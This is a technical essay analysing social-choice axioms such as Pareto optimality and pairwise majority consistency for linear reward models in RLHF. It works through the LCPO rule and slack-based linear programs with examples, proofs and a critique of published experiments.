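Ge and colleagues point out that a majority-only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality would also satisfy PMC. Suppose a profile has a feasible majority ranking. If every voter in a second profile submits that ranking, Pareto optimality forces the rule to output it. Both profiles have the same majority graph, so the rule must output the same ranking on the first profile too, as PMC requires.

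The theorem rules out the simplest way to satisfy both axioms, which would have been to focus on unanimous pairs and get majority consistency automatically. Majority-only rules can still satisfy majority consistency, as the majority-label loss does, but any linear rule that satisfies both axioms must use information beyond the majority graph. More information is not sufficient by itself, since ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses the full vote counts and still fails both axioms.

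### How much depends on covering every profile?

The theorem shows that each majority-only rule fails on some profile, but not how often this happens. For example, a rule that returns the ranking P1, Z, P2, P3, P4, N4, N3, N2, N1 for this majority graph respects every unanimous preference in profiles 2, 3 and 4, because two voters in each of those profiles hold exactly this ranking. In profile 1, it reverses one of the 21 unanimous pairs.

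A developer who knew that profile 1 would never occur could use this rule safely. Hollender and Kraiczy note more generally that guarantees in social choice theory usually have to hold on every instance, whereas the developers of a reward model have some control over the comparisons they collect. That control is of limited use here because the four profiles contain the same candidates and pairs and differ only in how people voted.

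Randomness does not help either. If a training procedure gives different rankings from different random seeds, each ranking still violates Pareto optimality on at least one of the four profiles, so at least one profile has a violation probability of at least 1/4.

Pareto optimality tends to matter less with more voters, because they are less likely to be unanimous. If each voter independently has a 90 per cent chance of preferring a to b, five voters all prefer a 59 per cent of the time, but a hundred voters do so only about 0.003 per cent of the time. With a hundred annotators per pair, Pareto optimality would rarely apply, and a rule that violates it in theory might seldom do so in practice. The risk is greater when the voters are a few written principles. The version without a cycle needs only three voters, which could be helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If a pipeline records only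 which response at least two of the three principles favour, it could train a reward model to prefer a response that is worse on all three.

### How much depends on linear rewards?

The construction needs more candidates than the features can rank in every possible order. Nasipuri and colleagues show that if d features describe at most d + 1 candidates, and the candidates are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), every profile has a linear reward that meets its requirements. The Copeland ranking is then always feasible, and the rule that outputs it is majority-only and satisfies Pareto optimality. The construction has nine candidates, so it would need eight features for this result to apply, but it has only four. Real data sets usually exceed the limit of d + 1 candidates, as the Habermas Machine samples did.

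Their own proposal shows how much the linear restriction matters. It adds slack to each candidate's reward, which makes any ranking possible, and discards some majority preferences when there are cycles. It chooses which to discard by counting each candidate's majority defeats, and it never discards a unanimous preference. The majority graph alone is therefore enough to guarantee Pareto optimality for the candidates in the data. But the slack is unavailable for a new response, and once a developer keeps only the linear part, the theorem applies again.

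A curved reward can also put Z first. For example, minus the squared distance from the origin is −0.16 for Z and −1 for every other candidate. The theorem therefore does not extend automatically to neural reward models. A model flexible enough to produce any ranking of its training candidates could follow the Copeland ranking, but this would guarantee nothing about responses outside the training data. Whether majority-only rules must also fail for richer classes of reward models remains open. Hollender and Kraiczy's negative results for polynomials and small networks do not settle this, because they concern losses that count individual votes.

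### What a data set of majority labels has lost

If a developer collects five votes on each of the 36 pairs among the nine candidates, records only the majority's choice and deletes the votes, all four profiles produce the same 36 labels. No later choice of loss, optimiser or regularisation can then make a linear reward respect the unanimous preferences in all four, because the labels don't distinguish the profiles.

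If every pair is labeled, the labels still allow a partial check. A developer can list all the covering pairs and use a linear program to search for a parameter vector that respects them all. If one exists, its ranking satisfies Pareto optimality whatever the original votes were, because every unanimous pair is a covering pair. In the nine-candidate instance the search fails, because Z covers every other candidate but no parameter vector can rank it first. A failed search means the labels cannot rule out that a trained reward has reversed a unanimous preference, but it does not prove that this has happened.

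Keeping the vote counts avoids the problem, and so does marking which pairs had a unanimous vote. Nasipuri and colleagues could identify the unanimous pairs in the Habermas Machine data because the data include every participant's ranking. In the nine-candidate instance, if the pair of Z and P1 were marked unanimous, a rule would have to avoid ranking P1 above Z, as each of the five voters' own rankings does. Ge and colleagues' second rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO, uses this information about unanimity.

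## How does leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality meet both axioms?

The Copeland ranking satisfies both PO and PMC, but a linear reward may be unable to produce it. Ge and colleagues therefore look for the feasible ranking closest to it, where the first position matters most, then the second, and so on. They call this rule leximax Copeland, after lexicographic order. Leximax Copeland uses only majorities, so it must violate PO on some profile. They recommend a version called leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), which also excludes every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.

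### The algorithm

LCPO needs the candidates' feature vectors, the majority's choice on each pair, and a list of the unanimous pairs. It then works as follows:

1. Compute each candidate's Copeland score and list the candidates from highest to lowest, breaking ties by a fixed order.
2. Go down the list and test whether some linear reward ranks the candidate first while respecting every unanimous pair. Put the first candidate that passes in first position.
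3. For the next position, go down the list of remaining candidates. Test whether some linear reward keeps the earlier positions as they are, ranks this candidate next, and respects every unanimous pair. Place the first candidate that passes.
4. Repeat step 3 until only one candidate remains, which takes the last position.

Each test is a linear program. Suppose the rule has already placed p₁, …, p_r and is testing c for the next position. The program searches for a parameter vector θ with

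⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ ≥ 1

for every pair (a, b) in a list of requirements. The list contains all the unanimous pairs, each placed candidate with the one after it, p_r with c, and c with each candidate that has no position yet. There is nothing to maximise or minimise, because the only question is whether a solution exists.

As in the feasibility test for a complete ranking, requiring gaps of 1 excludes nothing, because θ can be scaled up. A solution may leave some unplaced candidates tied, but a small change to θ breaks those ties without changing the required order, since no two candidates have the same features.

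These programs succeed where Bradley–Terry training fails because they put no limit on the length of θ and do not weigh one pair against another. In the six-candidate example, the unanimous preference for c′ over c is a constraint, however close together the two lie. If the copies lie at a distance of e = 0.001 instead of 0.1, the solver can return (2000, 6000), which puts c′ exactly 1 above c. The majority's ranking is feasible in that example, so LCPO outputs it.

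When k candidates remain, the rule needs at most k − 1 programs to fill the next position, because if all but one fail, the last must pass. The total for m candidates is therefore at most

(m − 1) + (m − 2) + … + 1 = m(m − 1)/2,

which is 21 for seven candidates and 1,999,000 for 2,000. This is the bound of order m² that Ge and colleagues state. Each program has only d unknowns, though it may have many requirements. The count is often much lower, since a position needs only one program if the first candidate on the list passes. A solution can also settle later positions. If the ranking that it produces already puts the highest-scoring remaining candidate next, the rule can place that candidate without solving another program.

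### Seven candidates by hand

The seven-candidate example in three dimensions shows what the rule does when the Copeland ranking is infeasible. Call the candidates at the positive unit vectors P1, P2 and P3, and those at the negative unit vectors N1, N2 and N3. The seventh, s, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The voters' parameter vectors produce these rankings:

| Voter | Parameter vector | Ranking, best first |
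|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2, 0.1) | P1, s, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1 |
| 2 | (0.2, 1, 0.1) | P2, s, P1, P3, N3, N1, N2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1, 1) | P3, s, P1, P2, N2, N1, N3 |

All three voters prefer s and every P to every N, which makes twelve unanimous pairs. The other nine pairs split two to one. The majorities agree with the ranking s, P1, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1, so the Copeland scores in that order are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

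LCPO first tests s, which fails, because no linear reward can rank it above all six of the others.

P1 has the next highest score, and it passes. The vector (10, 2, 1), which is voter 1's vector multiplied by ten, meets every requirement:

| Candidate | Copeland score | Reward at θ = (10, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | 10 |
| s | 6 | 3.25 |
| P2 | 4 | 2 |
| P3 | 3 | 1 |
| N3 | 2 | −1 |
| N2 | 1 | −2 |
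| N1 | 0 | −10 |

With P1 in first position, the rule tests s again for second position, and s passes because (10, 2, 1) ranks it there. Under the same vector, P2, P3, N3 and N2 each pass at the first attempt, and N1 takes the last position. The output is voter 1's ranking. The rule has solved seven programs, or two if it reuses the solution (10, 2, 1).

This ranking reverses one majority preference, the preference for s over P1, while training on majority labels reversed two. Agreeing with every majority would require ranking s first, which no linear reward can do, so one reversal is the minimum.

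### How unanimity changes the output

In the nine-candidate instance, four profiles share a majority graph, and every rule that depends only on the majority graph violates PO on at least one of them. LCPO avoids this because it can give different outputs on these profiles.

The Copeland scores are the same in all four profiles. Z has 8, P1 and P2 have 6, P3 and P4 have 5, and the Ns have at most 2. Suppose the rule breaks ties in favour of the lower number. Z cannot come first, so the rule tries P1 next. In profiles 2, 3 and 4, two voters rank P1 first, so P1 passes the test for first position and the output is P1, Z, P2, P3, P4, N4, N3, N2, N1. In profile 1, every voter prefers Z to P1, so plain leximax Copeland would violate PO by outputting the same ranking. LCPO requires Z above P1, so P1 fails the test. P2 passes, and LCPO outputs voter A's ranking, in which Z is second and P1 third.

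The restriction matters only when the features rule out ranking the candidates in order of Copeland score. If all voters prefer one candidate to another, the preferred candidate has a higher Copeland score and comes earlier in the list. The other can reach the front only if the preferred candidate has already failed a test, as Z does here.

### Why the rule satisfies four axioms

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity, though it does not satisfy separability. The proofs are short if we call a ranking admissible when it is feasible and respects every unanimous pair. In each test, LCPO then checks whether some admissible ranking begins with the candidates already placed, followed by the one under test.

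**Pareto optimality.** Any ranking that the rule outputs satisfies PO because the requirements include every unanimous pair. The proof that the rule always outputs a ranking uses the assumption that every voter's own ranking is feasible. Any voter's ranking respects all the unanimous pairs, so it is admissible, and at least one candidate can pass the test for first position. After each placement, the test just passed ensures that some admissible ranking begins with the candidates placed so far. The next candidate in that ranking can pass the next test, so the rule can continue until every candidate is placed.

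To show that the rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC), suppose that a majority ranking exists and is feasible. It respects every unanimous pair, so it is admissible. The Copeland scores reproduce it, so the list in step 1 is the majority ranking. At each position, the first remaining candidate on the list passes, so the rule outputs the majority ranking. The voters' rankings need not be feasible for this proof, because PMC applies only when the majority ranking is feasible.

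The rule satisfies majority consistency. If more than half of the voters rank a first, then a beats every other candidate and scores m − 1. Every other candidate loses to a and scores lower, so the rule tests a first. Candidate a passes because any voter who ranks a first has an admissible ranking that begins with a. This step needs the feasibility assumption, without which there might be no linear reward that ranks a first. Ge and colleagues write "at least half" in the proof, but exactly half is not enough. If one of two voters ranks a > b > c and the other ranks b > c > a, then half the voters rank a first, but a ties both its contests and scores 0.

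**Winner monotonicity.** This axiom concerns what happens when a voter changes their mind in favour of the winner. If the output ranks a first, and one voter then moves a higher without changing the order of the other candidates, the new output must still rank a first. The proof has three steps:

- Moving a up cannot lower a's Copeland score or raise anyone else's. With a fixed order for ties, every candidate that the rule tests before a on the new profile also came before a on the old one.
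- No candidate was unanimously preferred to a on the old profile, since a came first. Moving a up therefore destroys no unanimous pair. It can only create new ones, so every ranking that is admissible now was also admissible before. The candidates that came before a could not be ranked first then, and they still cannot.
- Any new unanimous pair has a on top. The old output ranks a first, so it satisfies these requirements too and remains admissible. Therefore a passes.

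The feasibility assumption ensures that the rule has an output on the old profile. The rest of the proof uses that output directly, so it works even if the voter's changed ranking is infeasible.

In the seven-candidate example, suppose voter 2 moves P1 above s. The majority on that pair switches to P1, which now beats all six other candidates. LCPO outputs the same ranking as before, but that ranking no longer reverses any majority.

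The tie-breaking order must stay fixed. Take three candidates whose features are the unit vectors, so that every ranking is feasible, and nine voters, three for each of the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. All three candidates have a Copeland score of 1. Suppose the rule breaks the tie in favour of a. If one voter changes from c > a > b to a > c > b, c still beats a, by 5 votes to 4 instead of 6 to 3, so the scores stay tied. A rule that broke ties afresh each time might now put b first.

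### When no linear reward respects every unanimous pair

Real voters may have rankings that no linear reward can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that LCPO may then return nothing. Every test includes all the unanimous pairs, so if no θ satisfies them all at once, every candidate fails the test for first position.

The rule can fail with just the three candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If every voter ranks the candidate at 1 first, no linear reward can agree with them, so the rule has no output, even if there is only one voter. If these three were the responses to one prompt among thousands, the rule could not rank the responses to any prompt, because all prompts share the same θ.

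Nasipuri and colleagues add that nobody can test whether voters' rankings are feasible without asking for complete rankings. But the rule can run without the full assumption as long as some linear reward respects the unanimous pairs, which a single linear program can check in advance. When voters disagree a lot, there are few unanimous pairs, and such a reward may exist even if none of the voters' rankings is feasible.

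In that case the rule still satisfies PO, PMC and winner monotonicity, but majority consistency can fail. With the same three candidates, suppose the voters' rankings are 1 > 2 > 0, 1 > 0 > 2 and 2 > 0 > 1. No pair is unanimous, and LCPO outputs 2 > 1 > 0. Two of the three voters rank the candidate at 1 first, but no linear reward can rank it first with these features, so every linear rule fails majority consistency here.

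When the unanimous pairs cannot all hold, a developer has to enrich the features, drop some requirements, or let the reward depart from linearity. Nasipuri and colleagues take the last approach, using a single program with slack.

### What the rule uses from the votes

For each pair of candidates, LCPO needs only the majority's choice and whether the voters were unanimous, not each voter's full ranking. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample of voters. Alternatively, a developer could fit a parameter vector to each voter's own comparisons and use it to fill in the rest of that voter's ranking. This ensures that every ranking is feasible, since each comes from a linear reward, but the rule then protects the preferences that the fitted rewards predict, which may differ from the voters' actual preferences.

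LCPO uses so little information that it treats a majority of 98 per cent like one of 51 per cent. Suppose 100 voters take part in the seven-candidate example, 2 with voter 1's ranking, 49 with voter 2's, and 49 with voter 3's. Any two groups together form a majority, so the majority graph does not change, and neither do the unanimous pairs. LCPO therefore still ranks P1 first and s second, although 98 voters prefer s to P1 and only 2 have P1 as their first choice.

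Voter 2's ranking would have been a better compromise by most standards. It puts P2 first and reverses three majorities, while LCPO's ranking reverses one, but each of the three is only 51 to 49. Summed over all voters, LCPO's ranking has 490 pairwise disagreements and voter 2's has 400. LCPO ranks P1 first because P1's Copeland score is 5 and P2's is 4, and the rule fills first position before any other.

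If the two remaining voters had also preferred s to P1, the preference would have been unanimous and P1 could not have come first. The protection that the rule adds to the Copeland scores can therefore depend on a single vote. This is less of a concern when the voters are three or four written principles, because one dissent is a substantial part of the vote, but with a large group of annotators, one careless label can remove the protection.

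### A small simulation

Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and say that they did not aim to outperform existing RLHF methods. Rawat (2026) reports a small test in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, using a version of the six-candidate example with the copies at a distance of about 0.01 and 60 per cent of the voters in the majority group. Rawat fitted both a linear Bradley–Terry reward and LCPO to between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons for each pair, across 30 random seeds.

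With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley–Terry reward violated both PO and PMC on every seed. Its violation rates rose as the data grew, as the failure theorem predicts, because more data brings the fit closer to an optimum with the wrong order. LCPO never violated PO, and it satisfied PMC on every seed with 100 or more comparisons per pair.

The PO result does not show that the rule could have found the unanimous pair in the labels, because the rule presumably received that pair as an input. If the noise has its usual form, in which the chance of a label depends on the reward difference times the scale, a voter in this experiment who prefers c′ to c picks c′ only about 62 per cent of the time. Five such labels would all favour c′ about 9 per cent of the time.

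On PMC, LCPO ranks a first even though the vote between a and its copy a′ is so close in the noisy data that 100 labels would give the wrong majority, or a tie, about a third of the time. It does so because the reward must be linear. The difference between a and a′ points in the same direction as the difference between a and b, so any linear reward that ranks a above b must also rank a above a′. In this case, the feasibility tests correct errors caused by having too few labels.

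Both methods ranked *a* first on most seeds, and with 2,000 comparisons minority voters fared equally badly under both. The methods differed further down the ranking. The experiment covers only one instance, designed to make convex losses fail.

### From a ranking to a reward

LCPO ranks the candidates in the data, but training a language model also requires rewards for responses outside the data. The final program always has infinitely many solutions θ, all of which produce the same ranking. Ge and colleagues do not say which one to choose, since their axioms concern only the ranking.

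LCPO leaves the scale of the rewards open. In the seven-candidate example, θ = (10, 2, 1) puts P1 ahead of s by 6.75. A language model that produced responses in proportion to exp(r) would produce P1 about 850 times as often as s, although two of the three voters prefer s. Dividing θ by 100 gives the same ranking but makes the two almost equally likely. Bradley–Terry training sets the sizes of the gaps from the vote shares, but with LCPO the developer has to set them some other way.

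The direction of θ also varies, and this affects which new responses come out ahead. The vector (8, 1.5, 0.5) is the shortest one that produces LCPO's ranking with gaps of at least 1, so it would be a natural choice. Now suppose that two new responses arrive, g at (0, 0, 1.2) and h at (0.1, 0, 0):

| Parameter vector | Reward for g | Reward for h |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: (1, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
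| Voter 2: (0.2, 1, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Voter 3: (0.2, 0.1, 1) | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| LCPO solution (10, 2, 1) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| LCPO solution (8, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

All three voters prefer g to h. The two solutions rank the original seven candidates identically, but the second ranks h above g. The first never reverses a unanimous preference for any pair of responses, because it points in the same direction as voter 1's parameter vector. A developer cannot tell this from the votes, which show the voters' rankings but not their parameter vectors.

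Hollender and Kraiczy argue that guarantees such as PO should extend to comparisons that are not in the data. LCPO offers no such guarantee. Rawat makes the related point that, in preference learning generally, comparisons identify differences in reward only for the kinds of responses they cover. A developer could add g and h to the candidates and collect votes on them, and the rule would then have to rank them correctly. Each added candidate also rules out some of the remaining parameter vectors, so the solutions that are left disagree about fewer new pairs.

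## What does it cost to write the axioms in as constraints when the features cannot express them?

When annotators agree on something that no linear reward can express, a developer can enrich the features until a linear reward can produce the required ranking. But richer features cannot resolve majority cycles, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. When majorities prefer three responses in a cycle, no reward can match all three preferences. Features that give two of the responses the same vector force a tie between them, which hides the cycle, and richer features expose it. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding features cannot raise the lowest attainable loss if the reward is free to ignore them, so this result presumably reflects how they fitted or restricted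 the rewards.

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features as they are and relax the reward. Each candidate receives its own correction, called slack:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c.

With candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, θ = 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle candidate give rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2. The middle candidate comes first, which no linear reward can achieve. Since slack alone could produce any ranking, with θ at zero, the method looks for the smallest total slack that makes the axioms hold:

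minimise Σ |ε_c|

subject to ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every required pair (a, b), and −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every feature j.

The sum runs over all candidates, and the developer chooses the positive margin η. Replacing each |ε_c| with an extra unknown t_c, where −t_c ≤ ε_c ≤ t_c, turns this into a linear program. Without the limits on θ, scaling θ up could make the margin negligible. Only η's size relative to those limits matters, because dividing θ, ε and η by η gives an equivalent program with a margin of 1 and limits of ±1/η.

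### Breaking cycles without losing a unanimous pair

The required pairs cannot contain a cycle, because no rewards could satisfy them all. The simplest version, LP1, always requires the unanimous pairs and adds the other majority pairs only if the majority graph has no cycle. LP1 satisfies PO and PMC, but a single cycle anywhere in the graph removes every majority constraint that is not unanimous.

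Take candidates a, b, c and w with one feature each, at 0, 1, 2 and 1.5. The three voters' rankings are w > a > b > c, w > b > c > a, and c > a > b > w. Two of the three rank w first. Majorities also prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and the voters don't all agree on any pair, so LP1 has no required pairs. It can return θ = 1 with no slack, which ranks c first.

The next version, LP2, drops only enough majority pairs to break the cycles. Such a set of dropped pairs is called a feedback arc set, and a poorly chosen one can discard a unanimous preference. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > b > c > d, c > d > a > b, and d > a > b > c. Every cycle in the majority graph passes through the preference for c over d, so dropping that one pair is enough. Dropping the preferences for a over b, a over c, and d over b also breaks every cycle, and no two of them would be enough. But all three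 voters prefer a to b, so a program that accepted this second set would discard a preference they share.

Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by ranking the candidates by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and dropping any majority preference for a lower-ranked candidate over a higher-ranked one. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate has fewer defeats, for the same reason that it has a higher Copeland score, so it ranks higher and the preference between them is kept.

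PO holds because every unanimous pair remains a constraint. If the majority graph has no cycle, LP2 drops nothing, and PMC holds. A Condorcet winner is the only candidate with no defeats, so it comes first in the order and keeps all its pairs. This gives Condorcet consistency and therefore majority consistency. In the example with w, LP2 (breaking ties alphabetically) drops the preference for c over a. With η = 1 it returns θ = −1 and a slack of 2.5 for w, so the rewards are 1 for w, 0 for a, −1 for b and −2 for c.

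None of this requires assumptions about the voters' rankings. A solution always exists, because the remaining pairs have no cycle and the slack can follow any order that agrees with them. LP2 therefore gives an answer even where LCPO returns nothing. It also solves only one program, while the number LCPO solves can grow with the square of the number of candidates.

Sorting by defeats may drop more pairs than necessary. In the example with a, b, c and d, it drops one, two or three of the six pairs, depending on how it breaks ties. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by Weighted Number of Wins Gives a Good Ranking* that when every pair of candidates has a winner, ranking by wins produces at most five times as many reversals as the best possible ranking. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, but if each prompt has only four responses, a developer can try all 24 orders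 and keep the best one that respects the unanimous pairs.

### How much slack the axioms can demand

Setting θ to zero gives an upper bound on the total absolute slack that LP2 needs. The m candidates can go in any order that agrees with the required pairs, with the slack falling by η from each position to the next and centred on zero. With four candidates, the slacks are 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, and their absolute values add up to 4η. In general, the total is η⌊m²/4⌋.

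Nasipuri and colleagues show that the slack can grow this fast with an example in which all the candidates lie within η/(4√d) of a single point and every voter submits the same ranking. No θ within the limits can then create a gap larger than η/2 between any two candidates. Each step of the ranking needs slack for at least the other η/2, so the total slack is at least half the upper limit.

Nasipuri and colleagues also point out that the total slack stays bounded for any number of candidates m if the margin η is at most about 1/m². This is largely because a smaller margin takes less slack to meet. The slack divided by η can still grow with the square of m.

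The total slack can be positive even when the features are adequate. In the instance just described, the candidates may all have linearly independent features, and then a long enough θ would produce the ranking without any slack. The quantity to check is κ, the largest margin that a linear reward can achieve on all the required pairs at once while θ stays within its limits. If κ is positive, some linear reward satisfies every required pair, and the optimal slack is zero exactly when η is at most κ.

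If η is too large, the linear part can rank candidates wrongly even when a linear reward could match a voter exactly. Consider one voter with the direction (1, 3) and candidates a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.05). The voter's rewards are 1, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a > c > b. Here κ is 1/24, about 0.042, which θ = (1/12, 1) achieves. With η = 0.01 the program uses no slack and θ gives the right ranking. With η = 1 it returns θ ≈ (0.95, 1) and a total slack of about 1.05. The linear part then gives c a reward of −0.045, below b's reward of 0.

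A developer can calculate κ with one more linear program. If κ is zero, Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities guarantees that there are nonnegative weights on the required pairs, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the feature differences x_a − x_b zero. These weights prove that no linear reward works, because any θ that satisfied every pair would have a positive inner product with that sum.

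When three candidates have feature values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can fit a voter who ranks them 1 > 2 > 0. A linear reward always gives candidate 1 the average of the other two candidates' rewards, so it cannot rank candidate 1 above both. With a weight of one on each of the preferences 1 over 2 and 1 over 0, the feature differences cancel, since (1 − 2) + (1 − 0) = 0. Nasipuri and colleagues describe such weights as a flow along the arrows of the majority graph, and the flow is balanced when the weighted feature differences sum to zero.

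### What remains when the slack is gone

The program sets the slack ε_c separately for each candidate in the data, so the data don't determine a slack for a response that no annotator saw. The developer therefore has to score new responses with θ alone. In the example with w, θ = −1 alone ranks a first, b second and w third, so w, the majority's favourite, needs its slack to rank first.

Minimising the slack does not even choose the best θ for this purpose. Nasipuri and colleagues show this with one voter and four candidates whose single feature takes the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. A linear reward can only rank them by increasing or decreasing feature value. A positive θ reverses two of the voter's six pairwise preferences, because it puts 60 above −1 and −2. A negative θ reverses four.

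With η = 1, the least total slack at each θ is 4 + 60θ for θ ≥ −1/62, and it increases as θ falls below −1/62. LP2 therefore returns θ = −1/62, with a total slack of 3.03 and four reversed pairs. The candidate at 60 is so far away that correcting its position takes more slack than correcting all the pairs among the three candidates that are close together.

The third program, LP3, is meant to prevent this. For each required pair it adds an unknown u_ab that is at least zero and at least η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩, which is how far the linear part alone falls short of the margin. It then minimises

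Σ |ε_c| + λ Σ u_ab.

LP3 relaxes an integer program in which u_ab is 1 if the linear part falls short and 0 otherwise. With a large enough λ, the integer program minimises the number of pairs that fall short, but large integer programs can take too long to solve. LP3 adds up the sizes of the shortfalls instead of counting them.

This difference matters in the example. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, LP3 with λ = 30 returns θ ≈ 0.016 and reverses only two pairs. The program they print does not do this:

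| θ | Reversed pairs | Pairs short of the margin | Total slack | Sum of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/62 | 4 | 5 | 3.03 | 5.10 |
| 1/63 | 2 | 5 | 4.95 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 125 |

Both the slack and the sum of shortfalls are lowest at θ = −1/62, so LP3 returns that value for any λ and reverses four pairs. But the integer program switches to θ = 1 once λ exceeds about 30.5, with a total slack of 64. A smaller margin would not help LP3, because it would only scale θ down in proportion.

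The slack in LP3 can exceed the limit for LP2, because θ now serves two purposes. θ can push a required pair apart in the wrong direction by at most Δ√d, where Δ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of a required pair. Steps of η + Δ√d between neighbours in the order are therefore always enough, so the total slack is at most (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋ for every λ. For small λ, a tighter limit is η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη|P|, where |P| is the number of required pairs.

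LP3 is closely related to training on majority labels. Its second term is zero for a required pair whose gap is at least η and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. This is a hinge loss on the majority labels, excluding the pairs dropped to break cycles. Every θ can satisfy the constraints with enough slack, so they only add a penalty on θ. The loss is convex, and distances between feature vectors influence which required pairs go unsatisfied, as they do in Bradley–Terry training.

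The deployed linear reward is therefore not guaranteed in general to satisfy PO, PMC or majority consistency, although the reward with slack satisfies all of them on the candidates in the data. If the fitted slack is zero, however, the linear part meets every constraint, and PMC holds for θ whenever the majority ranking is feasible and η is at most κ.

No choice of λ or η can guarantee PO in general. The required pairs depend only on the majority graph, so Ge and colleagues' theorem about majority-only rules applies to θ if the solver breaks ties consistently.

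Nasipuri and colleagues write that LP2 loses nothing on instances where LCPO applies. This is true of the reward with slack, but LCPO's output is linear and respects every unanimous pair in the data without any correction. A developer could get the same protection by requiring ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ ≥ η, with no slack, for the unanimous pairs alone. This would use information beyond the majority graph and work whenever some θ respects all those pairs and η is small enough. Nasipuri and colleagues do not try it.

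### The experiments

Nasipuri and colleagues compared LP2, LP3 and a linear Bradley–Terry reward by discarding the slack and counting the required pairs that θ reverses. Their margin of 0.00001 is equivalent to a margin of 1 with θ limited to ±100,000.

Their simulations drew votes from a Mallows model, which starts from a reference ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. A dispersion parameter runs from 0, where every voter holds the reference ranking, to 1, where all rankings are equally likely. The reference ranking came from a random linear reward, so it was always feasible. With 11 voters, 50 candidates, 25 features and 20 random seeds, LP3 reversed the fewest pairs at every level of dispersion, and LP2 used the least slack. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed many more pairs, and its disadvantage grew as the voters disagreed more. With six candidates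 and five features, neither linear program reversed any pair, as the theory predicts when there are at most d + 1 candidates in general position.

In another simulation they raised λ from 0 to 200. The sum of shortfalls fell steadily, but the total slack did not rise steadily. They attribute this to relaxing the integer program, but the relaxation cannot be the cause, because the total slack of LP3 at exact optima never falls when λ rises. The irregularity more likely comes from the solver's numerical tolerance.

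The real votes come from the Habermas Machine data. PrefLib, a public library of preference data, distributes them as 2,710 separate elections. Each sample has 500 topics with four statements per topic, which gives 2,000 candidates. A general-purpose sentence encoder computes each statement's 768 features from the statement and its question. Voters compared statements only within a topic, so each sample has at most 3,000 pairs.

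| Method | All required pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Total slack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP2 | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 0.00207 | 309 s |
| LP3 | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 0.00249 | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | none | 2,979 s |

The paper describes the result as a 16.12 per cent reduction in violations, but this figure is the drop in percentage points, from 17.51 to 1.39. The relative reduction is about 92 per cent. The percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so LP3 reversed roughly 3 unanimous pairs in each sample and the Bradley–Terry reward reversed roughly 17. The difference between LP2 and LP3 is small compared with the variation between samples, which had a standard deviation of about one percentage point for both.

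The slack was also small. With θ at zero, each topic would need at most 4η of slack, or 0.02 for all 500 topics. LP2 used about a tenth of that, so the features accounted for most of what the constraints required.

But these violations are on the same pairs that the programs were fitted to. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no held-out topics, although they keep only θ in order to score responses outside the data. This is a serious gap because the model has 768 parameters. Four statements differ in at most three independent directions, so if the features are in general position, the model can match every ranking in any 256 of the 500 topics, whatever the voters said. A low violation rate on the fitted pairs may show mainly that the model had enough parameters to memorise them.

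The appendix supports this reading. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the experiment after compressing the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most:

| Features, 500 topics | All pairs: LP3 | All pairs: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs: LP3 | Unanimous pairs: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
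| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 (uncompressed) | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With 150 features, LP3's advantage across all pairs shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 2, and the Bradley–Terry reward does better on unanimous pairs in all four runs. The Bradley–Terry reward also does slightly better on unanimous pairs in one of the four compressed runs with 100 topics.

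The likely reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss depends on how many voters are on each side. When two rewards are equal, a 5–0 vote produces a gradient in θ five times as large as a 3–2 vote does, while LP3 penalizes violations of both at the same rate. If the features cannot satisfy everyone, LP3 is therefore more likely to violate a unanimous preference to satisfy a narrow majority. Majority-only rules have this weakness, and here it appears in real votes.

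The fitting procedure also handicapped the baseline. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry reward with sequential least-squares programming, a general method for constrained problems, for at most 100 iterations. They limited every entry of θ to between −1 and 1, as in the linear programs. This limit hardly affects the linear programs, because their margin is tiny, but the Bradley–Terry loss has a fixed scale and may need larger parameters to separate statements with similar features. It is therefore unclear how much of the 17.51 per cent comes from the loss itself.

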